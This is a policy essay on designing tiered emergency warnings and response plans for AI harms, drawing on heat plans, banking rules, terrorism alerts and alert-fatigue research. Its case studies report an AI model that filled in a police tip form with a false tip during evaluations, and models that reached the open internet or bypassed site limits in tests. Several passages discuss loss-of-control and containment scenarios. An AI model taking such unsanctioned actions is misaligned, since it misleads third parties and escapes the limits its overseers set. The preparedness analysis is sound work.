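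If the rule is to issue an alert when an AI product harms people in several countries, psychological harm from chatbots meets the condition every day. Officials can leave the alert on permanently, in which case people learn nothing new from it, or exclude this kind of harm, in which case the plan no longer covers a serious problem. Heat action plans have a milder version of this difficulty, since people die of heat on many summer days when no alert is in force.

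Banks face a similar problem with fraud, which never stops, so they compare losses with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. The Bank of England also requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for AI, with warnings triggered by an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. Companies would first agree on common categories, then measure them continuously, and only then set tolerances. They need common categories first because OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap but are not identical, so they cannot be added together.

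A larger sample allows a tighter tolerance. Suppose a company checks a random sample of a million conversations each week and normally finds signs of crisis in 0.07%, or 700. If the conversations are independent, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about √700, or 26, from chance alone. A tolerance of three standard deviations puts the trigger at about 780 conversations, an 11% rise. With a sample of 10,000, the company would expect seven cases and the same calculation would put the trigger at 15, so the count would have to more than double to reach it.

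A tolerance for sudden changes can also miss slow ones. If the rate rises by 3% a month and the company recalculates its baseline every month, the rise never exceeds 11%, but after a year the rate is 43% higher. A plan therefore needs more than one rule. Gomez and colleagues suggest triggers for sudden spikes, sustained increases, and crossing a fixed limit in a particular category of harm. In this example, a fixed limit of 0.1% would catch the slow rise in the 13th month.

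Any baseline risks making the present level of harm look acceptable. With a tolerance set at half a million people in distress each week, only an increase would trigger a warning. Heat planners accept a similar trade-off, but they also run measures all summer. Ongoing harm from AI likewise needs a permanent programme at level 0, with warnings reserved for when the harm gets worse. The tolerance could also be stricter for children and people with existing mental illness, because Gomez and colleagues note that current severity scales don't account for who is affected.

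### What banks and disease control offer

AI law lacks thresholds like those in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures and cyberattacks at financial firms. As summarised by Gomez and colleagues, DORA's thresholds include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in two or more member states, and losses above €100,000. Firms must also combine incidents with the same root cause.

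A bank can check most of these figures in its own records within a day. The thresholds are low enough to include moderate incidents. The breach affecting 10,000 people, for example, would meet the user threshold at any firm with fewer than 100,000 users. AI developers could copy the thresholds for duration and number of users fairly easily. The threshold for financial loss is harder to copy, because victims and their banks bear the losses from AI-assisted fraud, and the developer may never learn about them.

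WHO requires countries to notify it of even one case of smallpox. According to Gomez and colleagues, the same rule covers SARS and new forms of human influenza. They model the third criterion in their own scheme on this rule. A trigger with no threshold suits events that are very rare, potentially disastrous and much easier to contain on the first day than on the tenth.

No test can confirm "loss of control" the way a laboratory can confirm smallpox. Read literally, the phrase might have covered every security test in the summer of 2026 in which a model reached a real-world system, and using it as a trigger could have led to several emergency declarations in a few months. The trigger has to be a condition that a duty officer can check at night, such as whether the developer has failed to shut the model down within an hour. Theft of weights is easier to define. The code's wording covers unauthorised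 access to weights or their transfer from secure storage, and it would need little change, though access alone may be too broad for the highest level.

### An illustrative plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks

The following plan is an invented example that combines these ideas with the structure of a heat action plan. It covers only cyberattacks. AI help with biological weapons would need a separate, unconditional trigger.

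| Level | Entry rule | Minimum duration | Stand-down rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Routine | No higher level applies | None | None needed |
| 1: Readiness | Tests or a planned release suggest that a new attack capability will be widely available within 90 days, or a near miss exposes a weakness that other organisations probably share | 14 days | Ends after 90 days unless officials renew it on new evidence |
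| 2: Alert | Confirmed AI-assisted intrusions run at twice the baseline rate or more for two weeks in a row, with at least 10 cases each week | 14 days | Rate below 1.25 times the baseline for two weeks in a row, then level 1 |
| 3: Emergency | Severe harm: an attack that probably involved AI causes a death, or stops an essential service for 24 hours or is likely to. Unconditional: someone steals the weights of a model above an agreed capability threshold, or a developer cannot shut down or confine a model within an hour | 72 hours | Attack contained, control restored and no linked case for 72 hours, then level 2. If containment is impossible, long-term protections in place, then level 1 |

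Only Level 1 relies on forecasts, and they are weak, so it should start only inexpensive work. The 90-day limit prevents a capability that never goes away from keeping the level active indefinitely. When the level expires, any precaution that is still worthwhile becomes routine.

The rate for level 2 is the weekly number of confirmed intrusions per 1,000 organisations that share reports. Attackers do not disclose how often they try, so the plan divides by the number of potential victims instead of the number of attempts. The baseline is the average over the previous 26 weeks, excluding any weeks at level 2 or 3 because including them would make the plan less sensitive after every crisis.

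If weeks under alert are left out of the baseline, and attacks double and stay doubled, the baseline never rises to match and the alert never ends. After 12 weeks at level 2, officials should therefore have to decide whether the higher rate has become normal. If it has, they would publish a new baseline and turn the emergency work into permanent protection.

The gap between the entry and exit rules at level 2 keeps the plan from switching on and off repeatedly. Suppose 5,000 organisations together normally report 20 intrusions a week. Level 2 begins after two weeks at 40 or more and ends after two weeks below 25. The table compares this with a simpler rule that applies level 2 in any week with at least 40 intrusions.

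| Week | Intrusions | Illustrative plan, end of week | Simple rule, end of week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 41 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 46 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 43 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 24 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 22 | 1 | 0 |

The simple rule starts two alerts in eight weeks, and the second begins in week 5, just after responders have stood down. The illustrative plan issues one alert but starts it a week later, which could allow more damage in a fast campaign. Officials should be free to raise the level early when they have other evidence, such as several hospitals reporting the same method of attack, but not to lower it early, because the pressure to declare a crisis over usually comes before the evidence that it is over.

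The rule for leaving level 3 borrows from the irreversibility criterion in the scheme by Gomez and colleagues, which covers, in turn, containment, control, the technical state of the systems and the effects on society. Containment and control are enough to end the emergency, because repairs can continue at level 2 and the effects on society may last for years after any sensible alert has ended. Stolen weights have a separate exit, shown in the last row, because nobody can recall every copy and one theft would otherwise keep the plan at its highest level forever.

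Every number in the plan is an assumption. The 24-hour limit has a precedent in DORA, but regulators chose it for financial firms. The doubling, the minimum of 10 cases, the 1.25 exit rule, and the periods of one hour, 72 hours, 14 days, 12 weeks, 26 weeks and 90 days are round figures that seem workable. When France set its heat thresholds, researchers knew the temperatures at which deaths had risen by at least 50%. Nobody has measured how a doubling of AI-assisted intrusions affects hospitals, companies or the public, so level 2 might begin well before serious harm or well after it.

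## Assigning responders to AI warning levels

The illustrative plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks has rules for entering and leaving each warning level, but it does not yet assign anyone tasks at those levels. Heat planners fill this gap with an action matrix. The gap is harder to fill for AI because the organisation that can change a model, the one that sees the damage and the one that can give orders are often different.

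### What each organisation can do

| Responder | What it can do quickly | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Block accounts, add safeguards, restrict or withdraw a model it hosts | Cannot recall weights that people have downloaded or stolen |
| Cloud provider | Cut off a customer's computing or access to a hosted model | Sees little of what customers do |
| Cybersecurity agency | Warn defenders, share attack methods, help victims | Cannot change the model |
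| AI safety institute | Test whether a danger is real and whether a fix works | Usually cannot order anyone to act |
| Sector regulator | Give instructions to hospitals, banks or power companies | Does not see how the model works or who uses it |
| Emergency manager | Keep essential services running, coordinate departments | Needs technical advice from others |
| International body | Pass warnings between countries, arrange expert help | Cannot force a company to withdraw a model |

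The most serious limit is on what the developer can do. A company can switch off a hosted model within minutes, but if attackers are running an open-weight model on their own computers, only the potential victims and the people who advise them can do much. A plan that relies mainly on withdrawing models would fail in those cases.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, recommends dividing responsibility according to who controls the models and applications, who has the information and who can respond. This is a sensible starting point, but if a hospital regulator has the information and a developer controls the model, it doesn't settle who decides.

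### Powers and plans in four jurisdictions

A government can have the legal power to stop a model without the expertise to judge whether it should, or it can have both but no written plan for using them. The table lists legal power, expertise and written plans separately. "None apparent" means that no public document seems to fill the role.

| | Legal power | Technical ability | Written plan for AI emergencies | Lead body |
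|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export controls, on disputed legal grounds | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None apparent at federal level | None apparent |
| European Union | The AI Act allows the Commission to restrict or withdraw general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office | None apparent; developers write their own frameworks | The Commission for enforcement, none apparent for emergencies |
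| United Kingdom | General emergency powers, apparently none specific to AI | AISI for models, the NCSC for attacks | None apparent | None apparent; the NCSC is central to the response to cyberattacks |
| China | Registration and security assessment before many public releases | The national computer emergency team, CNCERT | AI is in the national emergency plan, with separate guidance for companies | None apparent; the Cyberspace Administration issued the main rules |

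All four also have general plans for cyberattacks, which would cover many attacks that use AI. Those plans help less when the model itself is the emergency, for example if its developer cannot shut it down.

China has the most extensive written plans for AI incidents. Zhang and colleagues report that its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A national standards committee then issued guidance for companies that offer generative AI. The guidance sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and sets out what to do before, during and after an emergency. Zhang and colleagues still consider China's preparations underdeveloped, because current rules mostly cover harmful content and ordinary security failures rather than catastrophes.

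In the United States, responsibility depends a good deal on who has influence at the time. In June 2026, Axios reported that authority over AI was moving from two White House advisers to a broader group of officials, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was prominent. California and New York have filled part of the gap, but neither can coordinate a national response. California's emergency office receives incident reports under SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

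### Readiness in 24 countries

Qiao and colleagues also compared how well 24 countries had prepared for risks from advanced AI, using public documents up to 31 August 2026. They graded each country from S (the highest) to D on 22 capabilities and counted S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". They did not rank the countries. The last column converts their percentages into numbers of countries.

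| Capability | Share with stable arrangements | Approximate number of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risks | Two-thirds | 16 |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | 40% | 10 |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Under 30% | 7 at most |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | One-quarter | 6 |
| Controlling how companies deploy AI | One-fifth | 5 |

More countries can watch for danger than can respond to it, a weakness that heat planning shares.

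A country can get an A for controlling deployment only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A country with a clear power it has never needed to use cannot qualify, so the one-fifth figure partly measures how often governments have intervened. General cybersecurity rules do not count either, which probably makes some countries look less prepared than they are.

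The emergency response grade may be too generous. A country can get an A if it has a plan that covers AI, has handled one incident and has reviewed it afterwards, even if it has not named a lead body, held an exercise or arranged for anyone to answer the phone at night. The sample also over-represents rich countries (13 of 24), so the worldwide share with stable arrangements is probably lower.

### Eighty-one days in Philadelphia

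On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a site where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the tip form as though it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

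Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Until then the police did not know that an AI model had written to them, although the tip was in the website's records. Anthropic presumably had a record of the test as well, but nobody on either side had recognised the information and passed it on.

Only Anthropic had the authority to stop the tests. No law seems to have required it to tell anyone by a particular date, because nobody was hurt, no weights were stolen and the event does not fit SB 53's other kinds of critical safety incident. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company briefed the White House about this and similar cases involving government websites, and notified each agency concerned. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the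 disclosure led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems.

Anthropic also decided how the episode ended. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This was a substantial precaution, but no outside rule required it, and none determines when the company can restore access.

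Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, which seems fair for one tip in a spam folder. The delay is more worrying, because if the tip had looked more credible, detectives could have spent weeks on a false lead before anyone told them where it came from.

A shorter reporting deadline would not have fixed this by itself, because these deadlines run from the day a company discovers an incident. Rare incidents can stay hidden until somebody searches for them. In a separate investigation, Anthropic had to scan 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet during security tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A rule that only punishes late reporting gives a company no reason to search. If developers had to search their test records every week and notify anyone affected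 within 24 hours, the Philadelphia police would have heard within about eight days, if the search caught the tip.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

A month before the Philadelphia tip, the US government had shown that it could act quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered the company's Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

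The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it withdrew both models for everyone worldwide.

Researchers at Amazon had identified the cybersecurity risk behind the order. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, officials regarded Amazon's findings as proof of a national security concern, and the objections of Anthropic's chief executive did not change their minds. One official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. The disagreement was partly about how serious the danger was, and no independent body was responsible for settling it before the order took effect.

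The Commerce Department claimed the authority. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. An essay for the Harvard Law Review found export-control law a poor fit, partly because the government had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. Just Security notes that the government does not publish is-informed letters and normally uses them for particular trading partners that may be involved in weapons of mass destruction.

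The directive was also hard to reconcile with government policy. An executive order issued ten days earlier had set up a voluntary framework and ruled out mandatory licensing for advanced models. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the directive as exactly that kind of licensing.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, he let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models. By then, Anthropic had added safeguards against the risk Amazon had found, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

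Lutnick's stated reason was his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, which is a judgement about a particular case. No standing rule specified which test Anthropic's safeguards had to pass, who would run it or how soon the company would get an answer. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent framework for when to use it.

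The episode shows that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn quickly and that pressure can produce new safeguards in under three weeks. It is unknown whether the withdrawal prevented any attacks. Excluding Anthropic's foreign staff looks like a plain mistake, because a company repairing a dangerous model needs its engineers. An order written in calmer conditions would probably have exempted them.

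### Powers and tools agreed in advance

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues that governments should prepare their tools for an AI crisis now, because they will have no time to negotiate from scratch when one begins. It recommends drafting agreements that countries can adopt quickly, with the main obligations settled and optional parts for different kinds of crisis. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. A full draft existed years before governments were ready to agree, which sped up the final deal.

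The example supports early drafting, but Kigali addressed a slow-moving problem, and countries had years to argue about the text. In a crisis that lasts days, a prepared agreement will help only if governments have already signed it or agencies can use it without a new treaty. Chatham House considers the second option realistic for some bodies, such as the Financial Stability Board, which already coordinates responses to financial crises and could extend its arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

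Chatham House proposes national emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions. Officials could then demand data from companies, impose temporary restrictions and open international channels, subject to court oversight and strict transparency. The Commerce Department's order was as fast as this proposal envisages, but it had no published trigger and was not subject to the same scrutiny.

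Incident counts are too unreliable to justify shutting down a model automatically, so a trigger should start only minor steps by itself, such as calling the responders together and demanding records. A named official would then decide whether to restrict the model, and would give reasons for the decision.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, examine a harder case, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. They found no clear threshold for when such an incident should start an emergency response. Their recommendations cover three tasks:

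- **Detection:** Governments and developers should agree on what loss of control means and which signs would reveal it. Governments should also improve information sharing and track large computing resources.
- **Escalation:** Developers should write clear protocols and practise them. Governments should consider compulsory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns.
- **Containment:** Developers should prepare measures that they can use quickly and adapt to the situation, while researchers work on better ones.

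Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. This is a strong reason to let the duty officer act on incomplete evidence. The illustrative plan's trigger, a developer's failure to shut down or confine a model within an hour, could serve as the missing threshold, though an hour could be too long for a system that can copy itself. Many of the recommendations are for "government stakeholders", so each country would still have to choose an agency and give it a phone number.

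### One lead agency or several regulators

One method of attack can hit a hospital, a bank and a water company on the same weekend. If each regulator judged the danger separately, the three sectors might be at three different warning levels, and no regulator would see the whole pattern. French health directorates had this problem during the 2003 heatwave. A single lead can compare the reports, set one level and be held responsible for it.

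Sector regulators know more about how an AI incident would affect their sector. A health regulator knows which hospitals can work on paper for a day and which would have to divert ambulances. It may already have inspectors and legal powers that a new AI agency would need years to acquire. Many AI incidents also stay within one sector. If a diagnostic tool misreads scans, the health regulator can deal with it without putting power stations on alert.

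The Commerce Department's order shows what can go wrong when one department acts alone. The department moved fast because it needed nobody's agreement, but this also meant that nobody outside it had to check the order for side effects. An interagency review lasting even a few hours might have caught the problem with Anthropic's foreign staff.

It is probably best for one agency to set the warning level and the deadlines, and for regulators to decide how their sectors meet those deadlines. England handles heat in much the same way.

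Chatham House suggests giving AI safety institutes a formal role in crises, as trusted technical authorities. The institutes have the expertise, but much of their early access to models comes from agreements with developers. A company might share less with an institute that could order it to withdraw its product. For cyberattacks, the national cyber agency seems a better lead, with the institute advising it. An emergency involving a biological weapon would need a different lead, probably a health or security agency.

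### Binding or voluntary duties

Voluntary arrangements have produced useful information. For example, Anthropic published its account of the Philadelphia tip and similar cases, although it seems to have had no legal duty to do so. Companies can also change a voluntary procedure as soon as they find a fault, whereas a law may take years to amend. Heavy penalties could discourage companies from searching for rare incidents, so fewer would be found and reported.

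A voluntary duty is weak because the company decides when it applies. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no right to an earlier call. The June episode suggests that frightened governments will also abandon voluntary cooperation. The Center for American Progress argues that the Commerce Department's order turned the voluntary US framework into "an emerging system of de facto licensing". Companies then faced compulsion anyway, without the notice and safeguards a law could have given them.

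Anthropic said government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The company had just lost access to its best products, so it had an obvious interest in criticising the existing process, but it still matters that a developer accepts a binding government power in principle.

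The duties that other people's safety depends on should be binding: keeping a duty contact, searching records, notifying those affected and obeying a temporary emergency restriction. Sharing early suspicions and near misses works better with legal protection than with penalties. The EU code's principle that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing is a useful precedent.

### Responders for the illustrative plan

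Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* comes close to an action matrix. It is for state agencies whose own AI systems go wrong, for example by exposing personal data or miscalculating benefits. One person, the "AI System Owner", leads the response. When a system is causing material harm, that person should stop it within an hour if possible. The response team should meet and contain the problem within four hours, and most notifications are due within 24 to 48 hours.

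The template's deadlines are clear enough to copy, but it has no rule for who acts if the system owner is asleep or on holiday. It also covers only an agency's own systems, so it would not have helped the Philadelphia police, who were affected by someone else's.

The table below adds responders to the illustrative plan. It could suit any country with a national cyber agency and a central emergency unit, such as the UK's COBR Unit. "Essential services" means organisations such as hospitals, power companies and water companies. Deadlines run from the start of each warning level unless the table gives another starting point.

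| Level | Lead | Actions and deadlines | Nights, weekends and holidays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Routine | National cyber agency | Developers search their records for incidents every week and notify those affected within 24 hours of finding one. The agency checks every responder's contact details every three months. | The agency's duty officer takes reports at all hours |
| 1: Readiness | National cyber agency | The agency publishes advice within 24 hours. The AI safety institute reviews the evidence within three days. Essential services install priority security fixes within 14 days. | The duty officer can start the level. The institute has one expert on call |
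| 2: Alert | National cyber agency | The agency shares the attack method within 12 hours. Developers and cloud providers search for it and block the accounts involved within 24 hours. Regulators contact every essential service within 24 hours, and each service confirms within 72 hours that it can restore its backups. | Every responder has a duty manager with authority to act, and a deputy |
| 3: Emergency | Central emergency unit | The duty officer calls the responders within one hour. Within four hours, developers and cloud providers block the attackers or restrict the model involved, and regulators start plans to keep services running. The agency warns foreign counterparts within 12 hours. | All responders keep staff on duty day and night |

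At level 3, a central emergency unit takes over, as with England's red heat alerts, because the effects are beyond one agency's control. The duty officer stays in charge until the unit confirms that it has taken over, because a handover during a crisis is dangerous.

Suppose a hospital loses its computer network at 10pm on a Saturday. Its duty manager calls the cyber agency, where the duty officer learns that the attackers probably used AI and that repairs will take more than a day. This meets the entry rule for level 3, so the officer declares an emergency at 11pm. By midnight the officer has called the emergency unit, the health regulator and the main developers and cloud providers. By 3am the health regulator has started diverting ambulances, and any developer that recognises the attack has blocked the accounts behind it.

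Often nobody will know by 3am which model the attackers used, or it will turn out to be an open-weight model. The developers can then do little, and patients depend on the hospital's backups and the regulator's arrangements. Levels 1 to 3 therefore all include work that can be done without identifying the model.

Stolen weights also need a different response. Cloud providers should search for copies running on their computers, while the cyber agency warns organisations about what the model can do. Withdrawing the hosted version would cut off ordinary users without affecting the thieves.

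An order to restrict a model should expire after 72 hours unless the lead renews it in writing, with reasons that a court can review. The order should name the tests a fix must pass and the institute that will run them, and it should exempt the staff repairing the model. If only one feature is dangerous, the developer should be able to disable that feature and keep the rest running. The lead also decides when to lower the warning level, but cannot lower it until the plan's stand-down rule is met.

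Levels 0 and 1 could start under a voluntary agreement while lawmakers work on the rest. Level 3 needs legislation in place before an emergency. Without it, a developer could refuse the duty officer's request, and the government would again have to look for a law that might apply.

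## Limiting false alarms and alert fatigue in AI warnings

The illustrative plan relies on a duty officer who can call hospitals, developers and regulators late on a Saturday night. The people called will respond quickly only if most earlier calls were worth answering. That standard is hard to meet when the danger is rare, even with good detection.

### Checking a rare warning twice

Suppose 1 day in 200 is dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of dangerous days but raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. Over 20,000 days, it would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous days and raise 995 false alarms on the 19,900 safe days. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of warnings that prove correct, would be 90 / 1,085, or about 8%.

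The agency could require a second positive check before it warns anyone. If that check is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first one's, it confirms 81 of the 90 correct warnings and only about 50 of the 995 false alarms. The PPV rises to 81 / 131, or about 62%. But detection falls from 90% to 81%, so the agency misses 19 dangerous days instead of 10.

In practice, checks often share errors. Two analysts may rely on the same security company's report, and two AI models with similar training may misread the same log. If f is the false-alarm rate of each check and r is the correlation between their results on safe days, then on a safe day:

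chance that both raise a false alarm = f² + r × f × (1 − f)

Replacing f with the detection rate gives the chance that both catch a dangerous day. The correlation in the table is the same for both kinds of day.

| Correlation between checks | Dangerous days caught, out of 100 | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 82 | 144 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 86 | 522 | 14% |
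| 1 (always agree) | 90 | 995 | 8% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two checks' errors nearly triples the number of false alarms. A second check is therefore most useful when it draws on different evidence. If a hospital's network logs suggest an AI-assisted attack, the developer's account records would be a better second check than another reading of the same logs.

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models human analysts as the second check. The software alone detects 98.4% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 14.3%. When analysts review every alert, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7%, but detection also falls to 88.5% because they wrongly dismiss a tenth of the real attacks the software flags. If danger occurred on 1 day in 200, this review would raise the share of alerts that are correct (the PPV) from 3% to 39%. Real analysts might improve the PPV less, because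 the 88.5% figure comes from multiplying the software's accuracy by the analysts', which assumes their mistakes are independent.

A plan can act on a warning that only one check supports. Under the cost–loss rule, a PPV of 8% justifies asking a hospital to test its backups if the test costs less than 8% of the loss it would avoid. The plan can reserve more expensive work for warnings that the second check also supports.

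### The US colour-coded terrorism alerts

The United States has already tried graded public warnings for terrorism, a rare and deliberate danger. In March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks, it introduced a five-level scale, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later ran. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* lists the levels as green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe).

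The US Homeland Security Advisory System started at yellow and the national level never went lower, so the two lowest levels had no practical use. The level was still yellow in December 2010, according to DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010). A DHS chronology shows five nationwide moves to orange between September 2002 and December 2003, lasting 93 days in total. Later increases covered particular sectors. Aviation went to orange in August 2006 and stayed there until the system ended in 2011. Flights from the United Kingdom were at red for three days in August 2006.

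Federal agencies had to take set measures at each colour level, but DHS only recommended those measures to everyone else. Advice to watch critical locations more closely was of little use to households, and most warnings did not say where an attack might happen. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the police chief of Portland, Maine, learned of changes from CNN and received official notice eight hours later.

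After the London bombings of July 2005, DHS raised the alert level for US public transport to orange for 36 days, which cost transit systems about $33 million, according to The Washington Times (2005). When it raised the level, DHS said it had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States.

A task force reviewed the colour-coded homeland security alert system in 2009. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records the task force's finding that the alerts had worked reasonably well for first responders but poorly for the public. During the call, one council member said he thought New York and Washington had been at orange permanently. The chair replied that most of the country was at yellow and aviation was at orange.

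According to the task force's summary, which Security Debrief reproduced, a central fault was that the level rose more easily than it fell. The task force said that "the escalators need to run both ways" and proposed that raised alerts should lapse within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping them. This would counter the incentive to leave the level high, since an official who lowers it just before an attack will face far more blame than one who leaves it high for another month. The members split evenly on whether to keep the colours.

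In April 2011, DHS replaced the scale with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which the White House's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011) presented as more detailed. DHS's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* describes two types of alert, "elevated" and "imminent". Each alert expires on a set date unless the homeland security secretary extends or cancels it, according to Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*. Salisbury University adds that some alerts go only to the police or the affected companies.

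The new system had the opposite problem. Years after its launch, DHS had still not sent an alert to the general public. DHS later added bulletins for more general dangers. In June 2025 it issued one about the conflict with Iran, though it stated that there were no specific credible threats (DHS, 2025). That bulletin expired in September, as Newswav's *DHS hasn’t published a threat report since Trump took office* reports. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and DHS had issued no new alert by the next day, according to HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026).

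The public could not tell whether DHS had no evidence of a threat or had failed to issue warnings. An AI plan could avoid this ambiguity if its lead agency confirmed the warning level every week, even when the level had not changed.

### Alert overload in security centres and hospitals

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied a nine-person team at an American supercomputing centre. Its network monitoring produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only about 0.01% of them related to successful attacks. Almost half were benign triggers, where the software correctly detected activity that had an innocent explanation. At least 27% were failed attacks.

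The network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the same period. Removing false alarms would have saved the staff time, but they needed different evidence to find those four attacks.

Rewriting noisy detection rules can greatly reduce the number of alerts. Teuwen and Zambon (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, examined about 30 million alerts from two organisations, which had only 42 incidents between them in 390 days. A small minority of rules caused most of the alerts. An analyst rewrote some of the noisiest rules, for example to ignore failed attacks and limit repeat alerts. In 27 days of live use, the new versions raised 98% fewer alerts than the originals. They caught the same successful attacks in a standard set of recorded traffic, but the live trial did not test whether they missed any attacks.

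Ranking alerts can also help. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ranked them by context, giving most weight to how many different kinds of alert a computer or network address had set off within about an hour. In a data set with 44 true alerts among more than 9,000, the top tenth of this ranking contained 43 of the true ones, compared with about 29 when alerts were sorted by severity label. Analysts working through the top tenth of the context ranking would still have had to read about 20 false alerts for each true one. Seven of the eight data sets came from test networks with simulated users, and Uetz and colleagues did not measure fatigue.

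*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies of AI tools for screening alerts and found that only a small subset had evidence from real use.

*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports that 81% of the hospital doctors surveyed felt overwhelmed by the number of alerts, and 55% admitted dismissing them unread. The researchers then removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. The removed alerts had probably had little effect, but the result does not show that doctors read the remaining ones more carefully.

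*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where each admission produced an average of 48 alerts, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%, and staff accepted the new system more readily. If the redesign removed only insignificant alerts, about a third of those remaining would have been clinically significant, up from one in 12.

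Frequent alerts may also make people less attentive, although this is harder to establish. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses in the UK who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported less vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than 10. But workload may explain some of this difference, because nurses on the busiest wards may get more alerts and have less time for each one.

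*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) avoids that problem. Two groups learned to judge simulated security alerts, one from a training set with 52% real threats and the other from a set with 12%. Both were then tested on the same mix of alerts. The group trained on more real threats caught more threats and had fewer false alarms. People who rarely see a real attack may therefore get worse at recognising one, even if they are not tired.

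### Six design rules

**Low-level warnings should go only to responders.** The public would then get fewer warnings that most people can do little about. The directive behind the colour-coded system let officials limit warnings to selected audiences, according to the Transparency Policy Project. But the contact list may leave out people who need the warning. A dental practice may use the same vulnerable software as a hospital, but no agency will think to call it. At level 1 of the illustrative plan, the cyber agency could send the warning level to essential services and publish only the advice, such as which security fixes to install first.

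**Related alerts should be grouped.** One break-in at the supercomputing centre set off about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for the same kind of login attempt. An analyst needed to see one case with a history. A hospital needs one warning about an attack method, with updates as more victims report it. But grouping can hide a second attack inside the first. Uetz and colleagues note that attackers might launch a noisy attack on a web server to distract from a quiet one elsewhere. Grouping can also reduce lead time, because their best method waits about half an hour to see which alerts follow. An AI plan should start a new case whenever the method or the type of victim changes.

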